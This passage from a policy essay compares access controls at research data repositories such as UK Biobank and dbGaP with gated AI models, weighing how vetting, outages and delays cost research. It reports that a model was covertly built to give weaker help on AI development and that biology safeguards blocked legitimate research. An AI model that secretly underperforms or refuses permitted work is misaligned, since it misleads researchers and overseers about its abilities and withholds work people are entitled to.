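Ian Murray (2026), the minister who told the House of Commons about the breach, called it "an unacceptable abuse of the UK Biobank charity's data." He was criticizing the people who misused the data, and said the government had acted quickly to support the charity and expected it to remain a leading resource for health research.

A commentator quoted in Pulse, a magazine for British family doctors, credited UK Biobank with having "responded quickly and openly" but wanted clear evidence that it had learned from the breach. Matt Westmore heads the Health Research Authority, which oversees research ethics in England. In Progress Educational Trust's *UK Biobank accepts data security recommendations* (2026), he called the government's guidance an important step in strengthening confidence in how researchers use genomic data.

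Most participants have stayed in UK Biobank, which by May 22 had confirmed 158 withdrawals out of about 425,000 people it could contact, or one in 2,700. Earlier news coverage had led to 166 withdrawals over Chinese researchers' access and 31 over insurers' access. So few withdrawals suggest that the breach has barely reduced the data available for research, but they don't show how many people will refuse to join the next study because of it.

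### Copies and central platforms

A platform has an advantage over downloads because the gatekeeper can cut off every user at once. On April 23, UK Biobank began suspending access at 10:45 a.m. and planned to finish before the minister spoke half an hour later.

UK Biobank has no equivalent for downloaded data. Over 12 years, it gave copies of its data to more than 4,000 projects. It let about 1,500 institutions download data before August 2024, and about 700 have not confirmed that they deleted the data when their contracts ended. Many of the 700 may have forgotten to reply. The contract allows UK Biobank to inspect these institutions, but an auditor is unlikely to find a copy that a former student left on an old hard drive.

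But copies also protect research from a closure. With a central platform, a breach by one user can stop everyone else's work. If each of n users has the same independent chance p of committing a serious breach in a given year, the chance of at least one breach is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each user has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a breach in a given year, a repository with 1,000 users has about a 10 percent chance of at least one breach that year. With 22,000 users, roughly the number UK Biobank describes as active, the chance is 89 percent. The 1 in 10,000 figure is invented, and real breaches are not fully independent, but the calculation shows why careful vetting can't prevent every breach at a large repository. If every serious breach leads to a complete closure, a platform with many users will close often.

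After the breach, UK Biobank had to close the whole platform because any other user could have taken data out in the same way. If staff had already been checking downloads, it could have banned the hospitals involved and let everyone else continue. A second approved platform run by a different company would also have helped, provided it didn't have the same weakness.

### When US agencies stopped work

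Repositories also need staff to keep access open. In 2025, several US statistical agencies paused work on SAP applications because they lacked staff or money.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which measures employment, pay and prices, went furthest by suspending access to some of its datasets, then canceling the pending applications for them and nearly all the projects already using them. An economist two years into such a project could have lost everything she had not yet taken out, through no fault of her own. UK Biobank's users, by contrast, kept their projects and got extra time.

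The IRS's Statistics of Income Division kept its stalled projects on hold instead of canceling them. Review times don't cover what happens after approval, so an agency could also publish the share of approved projects that still had access to the data a year later.

The American system is less centralized than UK Biobank's because each agency controls its own data. If the Bureau of Labor Statistics pauses access, researchers who use only Census Bureau records can keep working. But a project that combines data from several agencies is disrupted if any one of them pauses access. If each agency had an independent 10 percent chance of pausing in a year, a project that depended on three of them would have about a 27 percent chance of disruption.

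Published data don't depend on an agency's staff in this way. An agency that runs out of money may stop updating a public dataset, but researchers who have downloaded it can keep using it and share it with others.

### NIH's country restrictions

On April 4, 2025, NIH barred institutions in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela from its controlled-access repositories, including dbGaP. The rule depends on where the institution is, so a geneticist in Beijing loses access no matter how well she has protected the data.

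The case for a ban is that no contract gives NIH much power over a laboratory whose government wants the data. Reviewers can check a scientist's publications and employer, but they can't judge what officials might later force her to hand over. After UK Biobank's breach, staff traced all three listings to Chinese institutions, which might seem to support NIH.

A similar ban would probably have prevented those leaks, but it would also have excluded Chinese institutions, which account for about a fifth of UK Biobank's successful applications. UK Biobank had encouraged them to apply, including at a meeting in Beijing in 2019. Only a handful of their projects have a known connection to the listings, and a researcher in China reported the problem. A ban would also not stop researchers elsewhere from leaving data in public code, as the suspension of the American university shows. Checking everyone's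 downloads would have addressed the weakness behind the listings without excluding Chinese institutions.

NIH cannot check downloads from dbGaP, because researchers download the data itself. This makes the choice of whom to trust more important and harder to reverse. A laboratory in Shanghai that received dbGaP files in 2023 may still have them. NIH can refuse to renew the project and order the laboratory to delete the files, but it has to rely on the laboratory's word that it did.

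## How far the repository evidence applies to AI models

The comparison between data repositories and AI models comes up mostly in work on biosecurity. In a memo on governing biological data, EBRC (2026), an American consortium for engineering biology, cited UK Biobank's 18,000 papers as an example of what a unified access framework can produce. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, proposes restricting access to AI tools themselves, such as models that design proteins, in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026). It wants developers to match access to each tool's risk. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a post from the University of Virginia, treats this plan and a proposal in *Science* for governing biological data as two approaches to the same problem.

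EBRC relies on a publication count, which is weak evidence about access rules. Nobody seems to have argued at length that repositories are a bad guide to AI models, but critics of gated models have raised objections that would count against the comparison.

### The argument in five premises

To get from repositories to AI models, we have to accept five premises:

1. Approved researchers do a lot of valuable work with controlled data.
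2. The gates prevent only a small part of the work that open access would have allowed.
3. Researchers can do most of what they want with a model without having their own copy.
4. They get access while the model is still worth using.
5. Whoever runs the gate admits researchers fairly and keeps access steady.

If all five are true, gated access to AI models can keep most of the scientific benefit of open access.

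The research from UK Biobank and the census centers is good enough to establish premise 1. Premise 2 is much less certain, since nobody has compared any of the three repositories with an open version of itself. In the closest cases, engineered mice and Celera's genes, restrictions reduced research by roughly an eighth to a third. Most of the benefit would remain after a loss of that size, but a third is not small, and mice and genes may be a poor guide to AI models, which people use for tasks as different as writing code and designing drugs.

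The other three premises depend on how AI models work and who controls them.

### Gated AI models today

Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names. Anyone can pay to use Claude Fable 5.2, but its safeguards pass many questions about biology and cybersecurity to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5.2 has looser safeguards and is open only to vetted cybersecurity and life science organizations, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

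This gate withholds less than a repository's does. A researcher whom dbGaP turns down gets no individual records, but a researcher without approval for Mythos can still use Fable for most things. The two models scored almost the same on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of how well AI agents do scientific research. Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 percent and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3 percent, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene.

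An average across all users hides how much the safeguards affect researchers in restricted fields. A virologist may lose most of what she wanted the model for, even if a mathematician loses nothing. When the safeguards intervene, biology questions normally go to Opus 5 and cybersecurity questions to Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. To judge how much such a gate hinders science, we should therefore look at researchers in the restricted fields rather than at everyone who uses the model.

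Security teams apply through Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which has three tiers. An organization applies once, describes its work and vouches for its security controls, and its administrators then give places to staff. Individuals can apply only for the most basic tier. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every organization for the highest tier.

OpenAI has a similar program for biologists, the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*. It is for selected institutions that have service agreements with the company. OpenAI considers each institution's biosafety, security and planned use of the model. A scientist at a small college without an agreement is therefore ineligible, however safe her project is.

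There seem to be no published figures on how long developers take to approve researchers, how many eligible researchers apply, or how much research the approved ones produce. Anthropic aims to reply to security applicants within seven business days, but that is a target, and the reply may be a request for more information.

Users report very different experiences. A security newsletter, AppSec Santa (2026), described getting approval from Anthropic within three hours. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a user whose verification had failed four or five times learned that the program allowed no retries or appeals. These reports don't show how common such fast approvals or final refusals are.

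AppSec Santa also suspected that Anthropic was looking for public work tied to an organization, such as conference talks and published vulnerabilities. If so, the screening favors people who are already established, as the census centers do. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) likewise warned that structured access programs could deepen existing inequalities among AI researchers.

### Preventing misuse and protecting privacy

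Repositories mainly protect the people whose data they hold, while restricting access to a powerful model mainly protects the potential victims of a cyberattack or a biological weapon. The possible harm from a model is much larger. That may justify giving up more research to prevent it, but it doesn't show that little research would be lost.

Repositories can usually separate useful results from harmful ones. For example, disclosure review can hide one factory's payroll and still let an economist publish the average effect of mergers on wages. When an AI model answers a biology question, the same answer may be both useful and dangerous. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. To develop it, scientists isolated toxic parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A safeguard that blocked questions about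 such toxins would also have blocked work on the drug.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked. An update in August cut the number of biology questions that Fable passed to a weaker model by about 85 percent in the company's tests. The update mostly helped people asking about lab results, symptoms or coursework. It may have done little for working scientists, because Fable still blocked questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design. Anthropic acknowledged that the model was not yet usable for professional biology research.

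When a developer can't tell from a question whether the answer will be put to good or bad use, they have to find out who is asking. This makes vetting more important for models than for data. Vetting is also simpler for models in one respect, because a model has no participants whose consent limits what researchers may study.

### Research with a model and research on a model

A chemist who asks a model to suggest new catalysts is using it as a tool, so she needs good answers and doesn't care much where the weights are stored. A scientist who wants to know why the same model sometimes deceives people is studying the model itself, and may need to look inside it or change it.

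*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) is the main study of what such scientists need. Bucknall and Trager examined the kinds of access that published safety research had relied on, and interviewed researchers about which kinds they considered most important. They found that insufficient access often limits research, but that needs vary greatly between research areas. They recommended that developers build research APIs, software interfaces that give outside researchers more access to a model than ordinary customers have, but don't give them its weights.

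*Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (2024) builds on this work and distinguishes sampling a model's answers, inspecting it, fine-tuning it (training it further on new examples) and modifying it. Each has a rough equivalent at the repositories:

| Access to the model | Nearest repository setting | Research it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Asking questions | An uncleared co-author of a census project | Using the model as a tool, and testing how it behaves |
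| Fine-tuning on the developer's computers | UK Biobank's platform | Adapting it to a field, and testing whether its safeguards survive more training |
| Inspecting it on the developer's computers | A census center | Studying how it produces its answers |
| Downloading the weights | A dbGaP download | All of these, plus changing the model freely and running it offline |

Someone who can only query a model has less freedom than an economist in a census center, who works with the original records and writes her own programs. Most users of gated models are like the economist's uncleared co-author, who sees only the results that leave the center.

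Fine-tuning is more like working on UK Biobank's platform. A researcher brings her own data, runs the job on someone else's computers and uses the result there. She may never receive a copy of the model she has trained.

Researchers could do much of their work on models without downloading them. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023) lists what outside researchers need, including a model's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes as it runs) and the base model (the version before the company trained it to behave as an assistant). A developer can offer the base model through an API. Shevlane suggested giving researchers special logins with deeper access and letting them study versions of a model saved during training.

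Premise 3 is therefore mostly true of research with a model, and could become true of much research on models if developers offered deeper access. It doesn't hold for work that requires changing the model in ways the developer hasn't anticipated, because scientists using a research API can do only what the developer has built into it. Economists in a census center, by contrast, can run almost any calculation.

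Access also includes information about the model and the time evaluators get, which *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) separates from access to the model itself. A team with full access for a week and no documentation may learn less than one that can only query the model but has six months and knows how the company trained it.

A developer could instead send the weights to approved researchers, as Meta did with its OPT-175B model in 2022. This meets nearly every research need, but as with a dbGaP download, a recipient can leak the copy. In early 2023, Meta gave approved researchers the weights of another model, LLaMA, and someone posted them publicly about a week later, after which Meta could not get them back.

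### When researchers need to bring the model to the data

Researchers who use controlled data have a particular reason to want open weights. If the data and the model both have to stay with their owners, researchers can't run the model on the data. Someone on UK Biobank's platform, for example, can't send participants' records to an AI company's servers, and an economist in a census center can't use the internet at all.

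An open-weight model could run inside the secure environment, next to the data, if the repository allowed it. A developer could also install a gated model there, but the developer and the repository would have to agree on who could use it and who would check the results. A researcher might then need two approvals, and her work would stop if either organization suspended access.

### Exploratory work

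Repositories are best suited to projects that a researcher can describe in advance, but researchers often don't know what they will use an AI model for until they have tried it. A biologist might try a model on 20 problems in an afternoon, find it useless for 18 of them, and spend the next year on one of the other two.

Requiring approval for each project would probably prevent more research with models than it does with data. The studies of satellite images and engineered mice suggest that restrictions hinder newcomers with untested ideas the most, and a model lets people test ideas unusually quickly.

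Anthropic's security program avoids part of this problem. Applicants describe their work instead of submitting a research plan, so approved users can explore within the limits of their tier. Someone who isn't approved can try an idea on Fable, but may not learn much if Fable passes her question to a weaker model.

Exploration also needs follow-up to check whether a promising answer was luck. This is harder when a company hosts the model. IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) notes that Anthropic no longer lets users of its newer models change the temperature, a setting that controls how much the answers vary. The consultancy advises researchers to record which model answered each question, since a safeguard may have passed the question to a different model. With downloaded weights, a second team can at least be sure it is testing the same model.

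### A company as gatekeeper

Repositories have their own interests. The Census Bureau asks researchers for work that benefits its programs, and UK Biobank might not welcome a study showing that its volunteers are easy to identify. But unlike these two repositories, AI companies sell products that research could discredit or help a competitor copy. Bucknall and Trager observed that developers had restricted access partly for commercial reasons.

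The launch of Fable 5 shows how this can affect research. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the model was designed to give weaker help with cutting-edge AI development, such as building systems to train large models. Unlike the biology and cybersecurity safeguards, this one gave users no notice. Anthropic had disclosed it in a paragraph of a 319-page document.

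A researcher measuring how much Fable could speed up the development of other AI models would have recorded a score that was too low, and she could not have told why from the answers. A repository could do comparable damage only by giving a researcher altered records without telling her. Refusing her application would have been better, because she would have known not to publish a result.

Anthropic estimated that the limits affected about 0.03 percent of traffic. The share is small, but it is in the field where outsiders study companies like Anthropic and compete with them. Jeremy Howard, who runs the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic could still use its best model for AI research while hindering everyone else.

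Anthropic apologized and made the limits visible within about a day of the launch. Public criticism can evidently restrain a private company that controls access. But the criticism worked because Anthropic had published the rule, and a less forthcoming company could have left it out of its documents.

Even under fair rules, outside researchers may also get less access than the company's own staff. *Model access for third-parties* argues that the gap between the models available to employees and those available to outside safety researchers might grow over time. A census center gives approved economists the original records, whereas an AI company can approve outsiders for its public model while its own scientists work with a better one.

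### The June 2026 withdrawal

Users can also lose access to a company's models for reasons the company doesn't control. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which returned on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, called the episode a "chaotic federal ban on foreigners" using Fable. In its notice about Mythos, Anthropic announced the model's return only for a set of US organizations.

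The withdrawal lasted 19 days, much shorter than the closure of UK Biobank's platform. But models are replaced sooner than datasets. Fable 5 came out on June 9 and Anthropic replaced it with Fable 5.1 on September 1, so users lost access for nearly a quarter of the 84 days in which it was the latest version. Researchers running open-weight models on their own computers could have kept working.

Researchers also can't read all the rules that now apply. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that the government finalized a framework for the most advanced models in August but declined to publish it. UK Biobank and the Census Bureau publish their access procedures, so applicants can see what they have to do.

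Premise 5 is therefore doubtful. Repositories do not always provide steady access either, as UK Biobank's closure and the canceled projects at the Bureau of Labor Statistics show. But those failures give us reason to expect interruptions at AI companies too, and the companies have commercial motives that the repositories lack.

### When a slow gate delivers an old model

An economist who waits seven months for 1990 census records loses little besides time, because the records can still answer new questions. AI models, by contrast, lose their advantage quickly. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that by December 2026 the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public.

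We can express the benefit of getting through a gate as a head start:

head start = L − D

If an equally capable open-weight model appears before a researcher gets her first result from a gated model, she could have downloaded the open-weight model instead.

New researchers at the census centers wait roughly 6 to 8 months for approval, clearance and the review of their first results. Suppose a company releases a gated model on January 1 under equally slow rules, and a chemist applies that day. She would get her first result from it between July and September, 3 to 5 months after she could have downloaded an equally good open model, around April 1. By July, open models would also have caught up with closed models released in April, which are probably better than the one she applied for.

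Disclosure review accounts for about six weeks of the census delay, and users of an AI model might not face a similar review. Without that review, the chemist would wait 5 to 7 months, which is still too long.

The result depends on which estimate of open models' lag we use. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found an average lag of four months since January 2026. In October, its *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer lag for cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, put the lag at 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can tune models to tests they have seen, so the private tests may better reflect the lag a researcher would experience with a new problem.

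| Lag of open-weight models | Head start with a wait of 7 business days | With a wait of 6 months | With a wait of 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months (Raschka) | 2.7 months | −3 months | −5 months |
| 4 months (Epoch AI, average) | 3.7 months | −2 months | −4 months |
| 6–7 months (Epoch AI, cybersecurity) | 5.7 to 6.7 months | 0 to 1 month | −2 to −1 months |
| 8–10 months (LessWrong, private tests) | 7.7 to 9.7 months | 2 to 4 months | 0 to 2 months |

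Even a census-style gate could be worth going through if the longest estimate is right. If a gate met Anthropic's seven-day target, the researcher would keep most of the head start under any of these estimates.

Biologists had to wait for Anthropic to set up an access program. On August 27, 2026, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* announced that the company had enrolled the first participants in a program giving life scientists access to Mythos-class models. That was 11 weeks after Fable 5 came out. On the three-month estimate, even these participants had lost most of their head start, and other biologists were still waiting.

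A long wait does less damage if the approval covers later models. Suppose the chemist waits seven months at the start of a three-year project and then gets each new model as it comes out. She would then spend the other 29 months about three months ahead of anyone using open weights. If she had to apply again for each model and wait seven months each time, she would never be ahead.

Open-weight models also limit how much a slow gate can harm research. An economist without access to census records often has no good substitute, but a chemist waiting for a gated model can use an open one that is three months behind, and her research may suffer very little. That is because developers have published their weights, not because of the gate itself. If governments or companies stopped the release of capable open models, the same slow gate would do much more harm to science.

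Gating a model also protects against misuse only until an open model can do the same dangerous things, because criminals can download the open model too. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes how GLM 5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates. A genome, by contrast, can identify someone for life, so a repository that delays researchers by months may protect participants for decades.

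### When no other model will do

None of this applies to research on one particular model. If a scientist wants to know whether Mythos 5.2 hides its intentions from users, she can't find out by studying a different model with the same test scores. L is then effectively infinite unless the company publishes the weights, and even slow gated access gives her something she can't get elsewhere.

A scientist also has to finish her study while the results still matter. Anthropic released new Mythos versions in June, September and November 2026. A scientist who applied to study the June model and waited seven months would begin in January 2027, after two newer versions had replaced it. The company might already have fixed the problem she was looking for, or introduced a different one. The June model might also be gone, since *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* notes that developers often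 make older models unavailable.

Whether Premise 4 holds therefore depends on both how long access takes and the research question. A wait of a week or two does little harm, whether researchers are using the model as a tool or studying that particular model. A seven-month wait makes a gated model nearly pointless as a tool if open models are only three months behind, and it limits research on a particular model to questions that will still matter after that version is replaced.

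### Gate features that carry over

Approving researchers instead of projects is probably the repository practice best suited to AI models. Models have no consent terms that a project must match, and one approval can cover exploratory work and later versions. Anthropic's security program already approves organizations this way. But someone else may end up using a trustworthy person's account, as happened at the Chinese hospitals whose UK Biobank data appeared for sale. An approved virologist could also change her aims, and nobody would review her new project.

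A developer can reduce this risk because it sees how people use a hosted model. By default, Anthropic keeps Mythos users' questions and the model's answers for 30 days to monitor them for safety. But a scientist then has to show her unpublished ideas to a company that also does research.

The case for decision deadlines also applies to AI models, but the deadlines need to be much shorter. The SAP's 12-week limit for a single agency would use up nearly all of a three-month head start. The deadline should also cover the time until the researcher can use the model. Anthropic warns that approved customers on other companies' cloud services get Mythos about five business days after approval, so even if Anthropic meets its seven-day target, these customers wait about 12 business days. A strict deadline might lead reviewers to refuse doubtful applicants because they have no time to investigate them.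 An appeal would help those applicants, and Anthropic has said it expects to decline some eligible applications incorrectly.

An expiry date is easier to enforce on a hosted model than on downloaded data, because the company can close the account. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defense and security institute RUSI, recommends time-bound access for outsiders who test models. But an expiry date can cut off a study before it is finished, and it makes later checks harder. Researchers could keep limited access after a project ends, enough to repeat the published tests but not to start new ones.

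Publishing metrics would take little effort and would fill the largest gap in the evidence. Developers could report how many people apply, how many they approve, how long applicants wait until first use, and how many give up. They could also ask approved users for their publications, as NIH does. Waiting times and approval rates reveal very little that would help bad actors get approved, though companies might object that detailed reasons for refusals would help them. A more serious problem is that companies would choose what to count. Even NCSES leaves withdrawn applications out of its review times, and a company that wants to look open has more reason to do so.

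Independent reviewers would address the conflict of interest, because they could approve a study that might embarrass the company. Shevlane suggested that a developer could let a neutral third party decide which uses to allow. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) recommends that policymakers create an independently mediated access program for researchers. But independent reviewers would know less about the model than its developers, and the company would still take much of the blame if the reviewers admitted someone dangerous. A separate review could also add another queue, as ethics review does at dbGaP. To limit the delay, the company could approve routine applicants and leave the independent body to hear appeals and any application to study the company's own models.

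Small developers need a different arrangement. A university laboratory that builds a protein-design model can't hire staff to vet users, so it may have to choose between publishing the model and keeping it private. NTI recommends that funders pay for new access platforms where needed and offer cheap or free computing to developers who follow its access procedures. A shared platform could vet a biologist once for dozens of tools, much as *All of Us* approves a researcher once for many projects. But UK Biobank's closure shows that a single breach could stop work with every tool on such a platform.

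The evidence from repositories is less useful for deciding how long to keep old model versions available, because repository data rarely become obsolete. Mozilla asks developers for clear and stable model versions, which researchers need to repeat one another's tests. Keeping every version running would be expensive, and an old model may have flaws that its developer has since fixed. A developer could instead promise to keep each major version running for a fixed period for approved researchers only, so that they could finish their studies after ordinary customers had moved to newer versions.
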